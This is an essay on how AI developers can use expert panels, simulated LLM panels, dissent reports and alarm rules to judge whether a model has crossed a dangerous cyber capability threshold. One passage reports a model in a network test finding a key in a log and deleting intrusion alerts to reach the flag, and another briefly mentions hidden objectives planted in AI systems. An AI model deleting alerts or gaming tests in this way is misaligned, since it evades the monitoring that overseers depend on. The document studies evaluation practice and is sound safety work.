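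The risk model multiplies several quantities, so differences in them can have a large combined effect. If a simulated panel's estimates of the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage per attack were each half the human panel's, its estimate of total damage would be an eighth as high. In some of SaferAI's results, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's. The human estimates may have been too high, but a developer worried about misses should be wary of replacing them with a method that gave much lower ones.

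Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels predicted hacking benchmark scores to within about 6 percentage points. To test whether the models on the panels had simply remembered the scores, Lorenz and Fritz asked them to recall scores on Cybench without any supporting information. The errors were about three to four times as large. When they provided other scores but removed the names of the AI models and the benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual scores fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The panels therefore seem to have used the information they received.

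They then repeated SaferAI's two human studies with experts simulated by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025. In the pilot on malware, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of the human groups by an average of 5 percentage points, and the Opus panel differed from the same group by 12.8. Both gaps were smaller than the 16.6-point gap between the two human groups.

The ransomware results were less reassuring. Against a baseline of 10 criminal groups, the human panel's median estimate for the most capable AI was 30, the GPT-5.1 panel's was 27 and the Opus panel's was 175. A developer that had used only one of the two models would not have known that their estimates differed by a factor of more than six.

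### Whether agreement between simulated experts is evidence

Simulated experts that run on the same model tend to agree because they are similar. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on one model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round. After they read a summary of one another's views, the difference fell to 0.5 points. When the same persona ran on different models, the difference fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4 after the summary.

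The personas also seemed to add little expertise. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical general forecasters changed the estimates by only 2 to 3 points on average, so a developer should not treat five personas on one model as five experts. Different models can also make similar mistakes. Kohli found that the nine models were worth about two independent judges. Lorenz and Fritz recommended judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between different models, because discussion makes a panel look more certain than it should.

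One ransomware question shows how a simulated panel can agree on the wrong answer. The panellists had to estimate the average ransom among victims who pay. Their information sheet gave a baseline of $550,000 and noted that 30% of victims pay. In each panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average across all victims. The human experts correctly used $550,000.

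In the Opus panel, the one expert that had understood the question gave $575,000 for the least capable AI. The summary after the first round reported a mean of $254,000 and described one estimate as notably higher. That expert then lowered its answer to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. This change alone would have lowered the mean to $194,000, further from the correct baseline. The corresponding expert in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others had mixed up two quantities.

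Both panels had a discussion stage that should have exposed the misreading, but the summary in the Opus panel highlighted the unusual number and not the reason for it. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question, every simulated expert's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. Rerunning the whole study took about 11 minutes and cost between $11 and $76, depending on the model. Simulated panels may therefore be most useful for finding ambiguous questions before human experts see them.

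### Deference and pressure to conform

Human experts can also abandon a correct answer, particularly if someone senior disagrees with them, and seniority is not a good guide to accuracy. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer a set of questions. The experts largely agreed on who would do well, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly. In the Great Barrier Reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise was meaningfully related to accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those their peers had recommended.

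The senior person on a threshold panel may be the developer's head of security, who knows the model best and has an interest in the outcome. An outside expert might reasonably defer to that knowledge, and it would be hard to tell afterwards whether the argument or the job title had persuaded the expert.

A majority can have a similar effect even if none of its members is senior. *Disagreeing on Whether Agreement Is Persuasive* summarises research showing that people tend to think a position is more valid when more of a group supports it. That is sensible only if the members reached their views separately.

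People resist some majorities. *Stakes and expertise modulate conformity in economic choice* found that the 37 participants in a gambling experiment very rarely followed a group with little expertise when doing so would cost them. The rewards were hypothetical, and the result gives limited reassurance about a threshold panel because everyone on it is supposed to be an expert.

Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink in their eight groups. If anything, participants were too attached to their first answers, typically changing only three of their 13 scored best estimates. But they exchanged comments by email, under code names, over ten days. A group that meets in person and must produce one answer that day may behave differently. In SaferAI's pilot, five minutes of live discussion moved the two groups further apart on one of the hardest puzzles.

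### Ways to protect independent judgement

To reduce these pressures, Jiang and colleagues recommend showing the first-round answers anonymously, so that reputation has less influence, and having the facilitator stop forceful people from dominating. Anonymity is harder to preserve in a small field. If only one panellist has tested power-station controllers, the others will recognise that person's argument.

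A private second round also lets experts disagree without having to defend themselves in front of the group. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues in biotechnology, kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus, to avoid peer pressure. The Sheffield framework's final stage lacks this protection because the group has to agree on an answer, but its facilitators can use a different check. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of elbow surgery, the facilitator calculated an equal-weight average of the experts' private distributions and kept it hidden. If the group's agreed distribution had been much narrower than this average without good reason, the facilitator could have challenged it.

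A developer can apply the same check to any panel by keeping the first-round estimates and asking each person who made a large change to explain it. A panelist has good reason to lower an estimate after learning that the browser lacked its normal protections, but not just because everyone else's estimate was lower.

Another safeguard is to run two or more panels that do not communicate. If they receive the same evidence and reach similar answers, the agreement is less likely to result from who happened to speak first. If they reach different answers, a single panel would have given the developer a misleading impression of consensus. But parallel panels cannot correct an error in the test results that all of them receive.

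Splitting the experts into groups may not reduce accuracy much. Hemming and colleagues found that the average estimate of all 58 people who completed both rounds was no better than that of a typical group of five to nine. Finding enough people is harder. SaferAI's nine experts would have made one group of five and one of four, and about a quarter of the Great Barrier Reef participants dropped out after the first round.

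### Fitting a panel into a release schedule

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz. The Great Barrier Reef study, conducted by email, took five weeks. Neither would have fitted into the 26 days between OpenAI's first conclusion that it could not rule out Critical for Astra and its announcement that the model met the threshold.

A panel could take less time if the developer prepares early. Hemming and colleagues thought that a two-day workshop could replace their five-week process, and Jiang and colleagues found that experts engaged well in live video sessions. Before it has a model to assess, a developer could recruit the experts, agree with them on what terms such as "many" and "hardened" mean, and set the stopping rule. The panel would then need to meet only to consider the results.

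### When a panel cannot agree

More time will not always produce agreement. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), where SHELF is the Sheffield framework, notes that a group may only be able to reduce the number of distributions its members hold, without settling on one. A threshold panel might likewise narrow nine opinions to two, one for each reading of "hardened".

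*Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides* describes a European panel that had this kind of difficulty. After one round, one expert still considered the most popular distribution unreasonable, and three experts proposed alternatives. The facilitator then added a fifth option whose upper and lower ends each fell between those of the other four.

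An option like that may help experts see that they are closer than they thought. But if they accept it mainly because it is in the middle, they have made the kind of compromise they are meant to avoid under the Sheffield framework. In a threshold decision, the panel could then report as its shared view a probability that none of its members believes.

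## The case for reporting the disagreement instead of merging it

When a panel is divided, a developer can ask for a report of each expert's verdict and reasons instead of requiring a single answer.

### Why a combined number can mislead

David Keith and Granger Morgan, who surveyed climate scientists together in the 1990s, warned against combining experts' estimates automatically. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), Keith argued that when experts have different models of how the world works, analysts should test the decision under each view instead of merging the views. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan preferred to show the range of judgments, because a combined distribution may not match what any of the experts thinks. His 2014 paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, also covers cases in which combining makes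 sense.

Suppose a developer asks two experts how many of 20 hardened systems a model could break into. The first thinks the model has learned a general method that works on almost any software, and expects 16 to 20. The second thinks it has learned tricks that work only on browsers, and expects 0 to 4. If their best guesses are 18 and 2, the average is 10, which both consider very unlikely.

Reporting the answers separately also helps the developer decide what to do next. The two experts expect opposite results on systems that have little in common with browsers, so the developer could test the model on those. A combined distribution with two peaks would show that the experts disagree, but not why they disagree.

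An average also depends on how the organisers chose the panel. Morgan recommended including people from every major school of thought, not a representative sample of the field. Such a panel might have one member who holds the most common view and another whose view almost nobody shares. An equal-weight average would treat the two views as equally probable, although the organisers did not assign seats according to how probable each view was.

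Morgan also doubted that anyone has much predictive expertise on some questions, particularly those that depend on how people behave. An expert may understand how a model writes malware but be unable to predict how many criminals will use it. Averaging several such predictions would produce a precise figure based on little knowledge.

These arguments are weaker when experts agree on how the world works and differ only in how they interpret imperfect data, because averaging then cancels some of their errors. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, found that experts' judgements differed slightly on some points and considerably on others. It suggested that the differences might reflect separate schools of thought, which analysts should often keep apart. It also suggested that some experts might be habitual optimists or pessimists.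 A developer needs to know the experts' reasons to tell which explanation applies.

### Testing the decision under each view

Suppose experts disagree about what limits the number of criminal attacks. On the first view, it is a shortage of technical skill, which the model would supply. On the second, it is a shortage of trusted partners and ways to launder money, which the model would not. The developer estimates what each option would cost society, including damage from attacks and the loss to defenders who have to wait for the model:

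| Option | Cost if skill is the limit | Cost if partners and money are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| General release | $900 million | $20 million |
| Release to vetted defenders only | $150 million | $60 million |
| Hold back | $100 million | $200 million |

Holding the model back is cheapest if the first view is right, and general release is cheapest if the second is. Releasing it only to defenders costs at most $50 million more than the cheapest option under either view. A wrong choice between the other two could cost an extra $800 million or $180 million, depending on which view is right.

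The developer can then check how much the disagreement matters. If p is the probability that skill is the limit, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

General release: 20 + 880p

Vetted defenders only: 60 + 90p

Hold back: 200 − 100p

Release to vetted defenders has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 5% and 74%. An expert who puts p at 20% and another who puts it at 70% would recommend the same option, so the developer doesn't need to average their estimates or get them to agree. If one of them put p at 90%, the disagreement would affect the decision and be worth investigating further.

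This method still relies on the cost estimates, which the experts may also dispute. But it can show which disputes the developer has to resolve before deciding.

### What consensus reports can leave out

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) criticised how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reported uncertainty. The IPCC's 2007 summary for policymakers projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. That range excluded the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would start to flow into the sea much faster, because the models could not represent this well. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise sea levels by about 5 metres. In extracts published by the environmental news site Grist, the paper pointed out that the range's upper limit was lower than in the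 IPCC's previous report.

The IPCC's summary acknowledged that the ice sheets might contribute more, and the full report explained the models' limits. But Oppenheimer complained in an interview with Peck (2007), *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, that the IPCC did not give the range and the warning together, and that journalists and officials therefore took the range to be complete.

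*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a published reply to this criticism, accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of misleading statements, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC may have left the ice sheets out of its range because no model could give a credible figure, rather than because its members disagreed. Either way, someone who remembered only the range would have missed the most serious possibility.

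Oppenheimer and colleagues also used the example of the ozone layer. Most researchers had discounted certain chemical reactions, and nearly all models left them out. Those reactions were later found to explain the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985. Some scientists had been concerned about the reactions beforehand, but official assessments had generally played down the uncertainty. This single case, chosen with hindsight, shows that a consensus can omit a serious risk, but not how often a minority's worry is justified.

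*Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, noted that experts' opinions are often more diverse than consensus documents such as risk assessments suggest. A cyber assessment could mislead readers in the same way if its first page placed a model below Critical and only an appendix mentioned that nobody had tested the model on industrial systems.

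### The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

A National Intelligence Estimate sets out the US intelligence agencies' joint judgement on a major question. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on authorising war, the agencies produced one on Iraq's weapons. According to *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), most of the agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. An important part of their evidence was Iraq's effort to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges that enrich uranium.

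The estimate recorded two different dissents on this subject, from the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau, known as INR:

| Who | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? | Were the tubes for centrifuges? |
|---|---|---|
| Most agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Yes | Probably not |
| INR | The evidence was inadequate to say so | Probably not; artillery rockets were more likely |

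INR explained that it accepted the Energy Department experts' finding that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. It also cited the very large number Iraq wanted, the way Iraq had tested them, and how little Iraq had done to keep the purchases secret. Deciding by a count of agencies would have overruled the Energy Department's experts on a technical question.

The dissenters' doubts proved justified. About two weeks before the war, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. But reporting disagreement cannot expose a mistake that all the experts share. The claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons was also wrong, and the key judgements included no dissent from it.

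The dissents reached the president. National Journal (2006) reported that his one-page summary noted the Energy and State departments' dissents about the tubes. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told The New York Times that "alternative views were shared" with the administration.

Many senators probably never read the full 92-page estimate. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* reports a survey of senators who had taken part in the vote. Twenty-two said they had read it beforehand, while the offices of 38 said they had not or could not recall. The true number of readers may be lower, since the survey relied on years-old memories and a former congressional intelligence official put the number below ten. Several senators relied on summaries and briefings instead.

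Those who did read the estimate could draw opposite conclusions. Patrick Leahy said its findings justified voting against the war, while Pat Roberts said it persuaded him that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The dissents gave Roberts little reason to doubt the chemical and biological claims. John McLaughlin, then acting director of central intelligence, conceded in 2004 that the agencies had not adequately qualified the key judgements, but argued that anyone who read the whole document would have found plenty to debate.

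The CIA published a public version of the estimate a week before the vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, found "striking differences" between this version and the classified one. A Senate committee criticised the systematic alteration of the classified text, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The committee cited, among others, a passage on chemical weapons in which the agencies had admitted, in the classified text, that they had little specific information about Iraq's stockpile. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, found that a draft of the public paper existed in July 2002, before anyone had requested the estimate.

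No one can know whether a clearer account of the dissents would have changed the vote. But the case suggests that a developer should put disagreement next to the main verdict, in a document short enough for people to read, and keep it there in the public version.

### The current US intelligence standard

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US intelligence agencies, now has formal rules for reporting differences of judgement. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended) directs agencies to consider significant differences fully and report them to the officials who use their work. Under the same rules, each document should still open with a clear main message.

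The standard also covers reasoning that a bare dissent might omit. Analysts should state any assumption a judgement depends on, explain how the judgement would change if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, identify evidence that would change the judgement. They should examine alternatives with particular care when an unlikely event could have serious consequences. If their view has changed since an earlier document, they should explain why.

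Analysts have to choose words for probability from a fixed list, in which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. The list matters because people can mean very different things by the same word. Morgan described a test in which members of a scientific advisory committee put numbers on such words, and the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000. OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out Critical for Astra was vague in the same way.

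The standard does not specify how prominent a dissent must be, and it protects the officials the agencies serve, not the public. A developer that adopted it would still have to decide where to put a dissent and who could see it.

### How AI assessments present disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent international review of AI risks, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It acknowledges that contributors differ on some points and that it does not necessarily represent any individual's view. A writing team considered reviewers' comments and incorporated them "where appropriate", and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, was ultimately responsible for the text.

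In the section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues mostly described uncertainty instead of opposing camps. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but were unsure whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks or would help attackers more than defenders. They attributed much of this uncertainty to weak evidence. For example, a rise in reported attacks might come from better detection.

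They did describe a disagreement about whether someone could secretly tamper with an AI system during its development. Some researchers feared that attackers could plant hidden objectives in it, while others thought security measures would prevent this. In the section on biological weapons, they also attributed different views to "some experts". They cited publications for these views, so readers can look up the arguments, but did not say how many contributors held each view or how probable they thought it was.

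Uncertainty and disagreement can call for different responses. If ten experts all give a 50% probability that AI has made attacks more severe, they probably need better data. If five say 5% and five say 95%, they may already have the data and disagree about what it means. "It is uncertain whether AI has made attacks more severe" would fairly summarize either panel's views. Someone deciding whether to release a particular model needs to distinguish the two cases, though the distinction may not matter in a broad review for governments.

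Developers' published decisions can also hide whether assessors share the same uncertainty or disagree. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed a threshold for biological and other weapons. Suppose five assessors each put the chance that a model has crossed such a threshold at 20%. The average would be the same if one assessor said 90% and the other four said 2.5%. In both cases, a developer could say that it "cannot rule out" that the model has crossed the threshold, even though the assessor who said 90% may have seen something important.

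OpenAI's safety document for Astra gave a verdict on the cyber threshold without individual assessors' views. The UK AI Security Institute's statement about its own tests likewise gave the institute's position but not its individual testers' views.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as published in July 2025, asks developers that sign it to include available reports from independent external evaluators in the model report they send to the regulator, the AI Office, subject to confidentiality. Officials can therefore read an evaluator's reservations in the evaluator's own words. However, if a report contains only test results, officials can't tell whether the evaluator thought the model had crossed a threshold.

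### What a useful dissent report would contain

A dissent report should give each expert's verdict, preferably with a probability, and the reading of the threshold on which it depends. It should also identify the evidence that divides the experts and what would change each person's mind. Here is how three specialists' views of an imaginary model might look, if the question were whether it had met OpenAI's Critical definition:

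| Specialist | Verdict | Reading of "many" critical systems | Main evidence | What would change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser researcher | Over (85%) | Several of the most widely used hardened products | The model broke into a browser and an operating system | Failure on the next three comparable products |
| Control-systems engineer | Under (15%) | Systems in several industries, including power and banking | Nobody tested the model on industrial equipment | Working exploits for two of five common power-station controllers |
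| Penetration tester | Unsure (45%) | Same as the browser researcher | The model had the source code, which attackers often lack | A successful repeat of the browser test without the source code |

Only the penetration tester finds the case finely balanced, but a reader who saw just the average probability, about 48%, might think all three experts do. The browser researcher and the engineer may disagree mainly about the definition. To find out, the developer could ask the engineer for a second probability using the researcher's reading. If the engineer then said 80%, the developer would know it had to clarify its policy and that more browser tests would not help.

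The penetration tester's doubt is about evidence. Bengio and colleagues reported that results from tests where a model can analyse source code do not reliably carry over to attacks without that access. A repeat test could therefore raise or lower the tester's estimate substantially.

The report should also say why an expert discounts evidence that others find convincing. In Morgan's interviews, a junior colleague who knew the research would sometimes point out that an expert's answer conflicted with another group's results. Occasionally the expert admitted forgetting those results, but more often the expert knew about them and distrusted the group's instruments. An expert on a cyber panel might similarly discount a model's perfect benchmark score because they think the model had memorised the answers.

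Experts also need a way to decline a question. In the flame-retardant study, experts complained that they could only choose "very low confidence" when a subject was outside their expertise. If the control-systems engineer knows nothing about browsers, a blank entry would be more informative than a guess of 50%.

The Carnegie Endowment later set the Iraq estimate's main claims and the dissents side by side in a table. A developer could put a similar table on the first page of its assessment, just below the overall verdict.

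### Objections to reporting the split

A go or no-go decision still needs one answer. When The New York Times asked about the aluminium tubes, a White House spokesman replied that intelligence officials sometimes have to make tough assessments about competing interpretations of the facts. A dissent report does not provide a way to do this, so a developer would still need an aggregation rule or a person with the authority to decide. The developer could require that person to write down which view they relied on and why they rejected the others. Unlike a rule that makes dissent binding, this would let the decision-maker overrule a dissenter, but they would have to answer the dissenter's argument.

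Readers may also choose whichever view suits them. An executive who wanted to release the imaginary model could quote only the engineer's 15%. Oppenheimer answered a similar concern from Peck by saying he expected opponents of climate action to exploit any published disagreement, but thought scientists should not let this paralyse them. He had also seen the writer Bjørn Lomborg cite the IPCC's agreed range to argue that sea-level rise was no big deal, so a consensus figure does not prevent selective quotation either. A developer could at least commit to publishing the full table whenever it quotes one expert's verdict.

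Experts who dissent by name may come under pressure. INR dissented as an organisation, which gave its individual analysts some protection. A freelance specialist who publicly contradicts a developer could lose future work. The developer could publish each expert's field without their name, but that would make conflicts of interest harder to spot. One compromise is to give the names only to the board committee or a regulator. Experts would also benefit from being able to complain in confidence to someone independent. US intelligence analysts can take concerns about bias or political pressure to an ombuds, who reports to a senior official but operates independently.

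Some details of the disagreement could help attackers, especially if a dissent depends on an unpatched flaw. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in research on biological and chemical weapons, where publishing a study's results may itself be dangerous. A developer may therefore need a full report for decision-makers and a shorter one for the public.

The Iraq estimate shows how much a public version can differ from the original. To prevent this, the developer could let each expert approve the public wording of their own entry. It could also always publish the probabilities and how each expert interpreted the threshold, since these are rarely sensitive. In the example above, it could publish the engineer's entry in full, but might have to leave the browser's name out of the browser researcher's entry until the manufacturer had fixed the flaw.

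## The case for acting on a minority's alarm

A decision-maker who reads a dissent report can still overrule the dissenters. A developer can give up some of that freedom by committing in advance to act on a minority alarm, in which one or a few experts judge that the model has crossed the threshold but most of the panel disagrees.

### Why a few experts may be right

A developer can end an unnecessary hold as soon as someone shows that the model is under the threshold, but cannot fully undo a miss, because attackers keep any exploits they have already built.

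A lone expert may also have evidence that the others lack. Suppose nine experts start from a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. An expert who tests the model on the systems where the danger lies has a 60% chance of raising the alarm if it has crossed and a 10% chance if it has not, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 6. If only one expert ran those tests, the other eight experts' silence is not evidence, and the alarm raises the odds from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. But if all nine ran the tests and reached their conclusions independently, each silent expert would multiply the odds by 4/9, and eight of them would bring the probability down to about 0.1%. A developer therefore needs to know what each expert examined to judge how much weight a lone alarm deserves.

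Outside experts rarely see a developer's strongest models. However, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe those models can be safely released.

It is also easier to show that a model can do something than that it cannot. One working exploit proves that a model can break into a system, but failures prove much less. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt will fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, so a tester who saw 100 failures could not confidently rule out that success rate. A criminal who made 100 attempts with the same model would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Time limits cause a similar problem. Astra's first working browser exploit took 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have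 recorded a failure.

### "Cannot rule out" as a rule

Under a "cannot rule out" rule, people who want to avoid restrictions on a model have to show that it has not crossed a threshold, whereas usually people who want the restrictions have to show that it has.

Anthropic followed a rule of this kind when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It explained that its policy required them for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic could not conclude this about Claude Opus 4 because the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on important tests. Anthropic could remove the safeguards later if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

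OpenAI applied similar reasoning to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It had a test for each of the three skills it thought a severe cyberattack would need: finding and exploiting serious flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI considered strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it had ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex, which was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. OpenAI admitted that it could not be certain but treated the model as High, even though it had solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which Irregular used to test long, multi-stage attacks.

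The "cannot rule out" rule differs from giving each expert a veto over release. Suppose a developer considers a crossing ruled out when its safety group puts the chance below 5%. If every expert puts the chance at 20%, none of them believes the model has crossed the threshold, so none would raise an alarm, but the rule would still require stronger safeguards. Now suppose one expert is convinced that the model has crossed because it solved a very hard task, and the others show that the answer had leaked into its training data. An expert with a veto could still block the release. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the group could accept the explanation and allow the release if the remaining evidence brought its estimate below 5%.

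The 5% figure matters because testing can never bring the chance to zero. Without a stated limit, a developer could apply "cannot rule out" to any capable model, or decline to apply it to any model it wanted to release.

Even with a limit, the rule becomes less informative once models pass all the easy tests. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models did too well for it to argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. If every new model is in this zone, a developer learns little from finding that it cannot rule out a crossing, and may learn more from one expert's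 specific alarm.

### How many alarms should be enough

Suppose each of nine experts gives a yes-or-no verdict. As before, each has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 60% chance of detecting a true crossing, and their errors are independent. The chance that exactly k of them raise the alarm is:

P(k) = [9! / (k! (9 − k)!)] × q^k × (1 − q)^(9 − k)

Here q is 0.1 if the model is under the threshold and 0.6 if it is over. The chance that nobody raises a false alarm is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so acting on a single alarm would hold back 61% of models that are under the threshold. It would miss a true crossing only if all nine experts failed to notice it, which has a probability of 0.4⁹. The other rows come from adding up the values of P(k):

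| Alarms needed to hold the model back | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 5 (a majority) | 0.09% | 27% |

Requiring a majority of experts to raise the alarm almost never holds back a model that hasn't crossed the threshold, but it misses more than a quarter of the models that have. On average, 5.4 experts raise the alarm about a model that has crossed, barely more than the five needed for a majority.

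Alarms from three experts can be good evidence of a crossing even when six others disagree. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a crossing by 6 and each dissent multiplies them by 4/9, so together the nine judgments multiply the odds by about 1.7. The odds rise despite the majority's view because these experts miss real crossings much more often than they raise false alarms.

The best rule depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If one in five of the models that reach the panel has crossed the threshold, requiring three alarms gives the lowest expected harm when a miss is between about 2.4 and 32 times as harmful as a false alarm. Requiring two is best between about 32 and 440 times, and acting on one is best only above that.

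A severe cyber disaster could meet that condition. If a false alarm costs $500 million and a disaster costs $300 billion, the ratio is 600 to 1. But not every miss leads to a disaster. If one in ten did, the ratio would fall to 60 to 1, and the developer should wait for two alarms.

According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting works well only if individuals are right more often than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. Experts could fail the first condition if the danger is unfamiliar. If nine experts each independently detected only 40% of true crossings, a majority vote would miss 73% of them, compared with 60% for a single expert. Acting when at least three experts raised an alarm would miss 23%.

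Requiring only a few alarms protects less against misses when experts' verdicts are correlated. Suppose that all nine experts rely on the same evidence and give the same verdict half the time, and judge independently the other half. Any two verdicts then have a correlation of 0.5, and averaging nine experts is worth about as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones. Acting on one alarm gives 36% false alarms and 20% misses, requiring three gives 8% and 21%, and requiring a majority gives 5% and 33%. The single-alarm rule no longer prevents almost all misses, because evidence that misleads one expert often misleads everyone. Requiring three alarms causes far fewer false alarms with only slightly more misses. If all nine experts always agreed, every rule would have a single expert's rates of 10% false alarms and 40% misses. A developer that shows all its experts the same test report may therefore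 reduce misses more by giving some of them separate access to the model than by requiring fewer alarms.

### Asking for evidence that others can reproduce

A developer can ask whoever raised an alarm for evidence that someone else can check, rather than just counting alarms, which ignores the reasons for them. Such checks are often possible in cybersecurity because another tester can run the same exploit.

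OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex show why this is useful. In one exercise, the model had to get through a simulated network without setting off too many intrusion alerts. It set them off, but found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and retrieved the flag. In another, it was meant to exploit faulty encryption but got the password from a logging service instead. OpenAI fixed both oversights and reran the exercises. The model failed the first and solved the second as intended.

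Either original result would have given an expert a real reason to raise the alarm, but the retest confirmed only the second. Because OpenAI considered the trick in the first realistic, that result still showed that the model could take advantage of a careless administrator, though not that it could evade a well-run detection system.

Some alarms are not based on a result that other testers could reproduce. For example, an expert may worry that the tests were too short. The developer could then run the test that the expert said in the dissent report could change their mind, unless the alarm depends only on how the expert interprets the threshold.

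### The surprisingly popular method

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a way to judge a minority view when nobody can check the answer. Each person answers a yes-or-no question and also predicts what share of the others will say yes. The organisers then choose the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

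Their example was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said "yes" because it is a large, famous city, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said "no" but expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual share of "yes" answers, so the correct answer, "no", was the surprisingly popular one.

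The method works because the informed minority understands why others make the mistake, while the majority doesn't expect much dissent. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if the answer were no, and 90% if it were yes. People who know these figures but are unsure of the answer will predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If the actual share is 60%, fewer people said yes than predicted, so the answer is no.

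Prelec and colleagues tried the method on 490 items, including questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would split fairly evenly and the method could rarely overturn the majority.

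The art study is the most relevant to a capability threshold. Both professionals and laypeople knew that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so they hesitated to put an unfamiliar work in that category. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority vote among professionals had only a 10% chance, because voting counted the same general knowledge about prices once for each person. The surprisingly popular method lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%. Cyber experts who all know that few models have ever reached Critical might be too cautious in the same way.

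A threshold panel is much smaller than the groups in these studies, which had 20 to 51 people. The mathematical proof assumes infinitely many respondents. In simulations, Prelec and colleagues found that the method was almost infallible with large samples and good but imperfect with small ones. With nine experts, each vote is worth 11 percentage points. If they predict on average that 24% will say "over", that answer is surprisingly popular with three alarms (33%) but not with two (22%), so one person can reverse the verdict. Many threshold decisions would involve few people. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic based one capability finding, about whether its models could automate AI research, mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

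The method is also open to manipulation. In the two-alarm case, suppose all nine experts honestly predict 24%. If one enters 0% instead, the average falls to 21% and "over" wins without anyone changing their verdict. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the original method assumes people do not answer strategically. Prelec and colleagues suggested paying people through a scoring system that rewards honest answers, but the payment may matter little to someone whose employer has billions of dollars at stake.

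A more basic difficulty is that experts must have some idea how their colleagues would vote if the model had crossed the threshold and if it had not. They may not be able to predict this when a model is the first of its kind. A surprisingly popular alarm is a good reason to investigate further, but with a small panel it is a weak basis for a final verdict.

### The engineers' objection before the Challenger launch

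On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged their evidence. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

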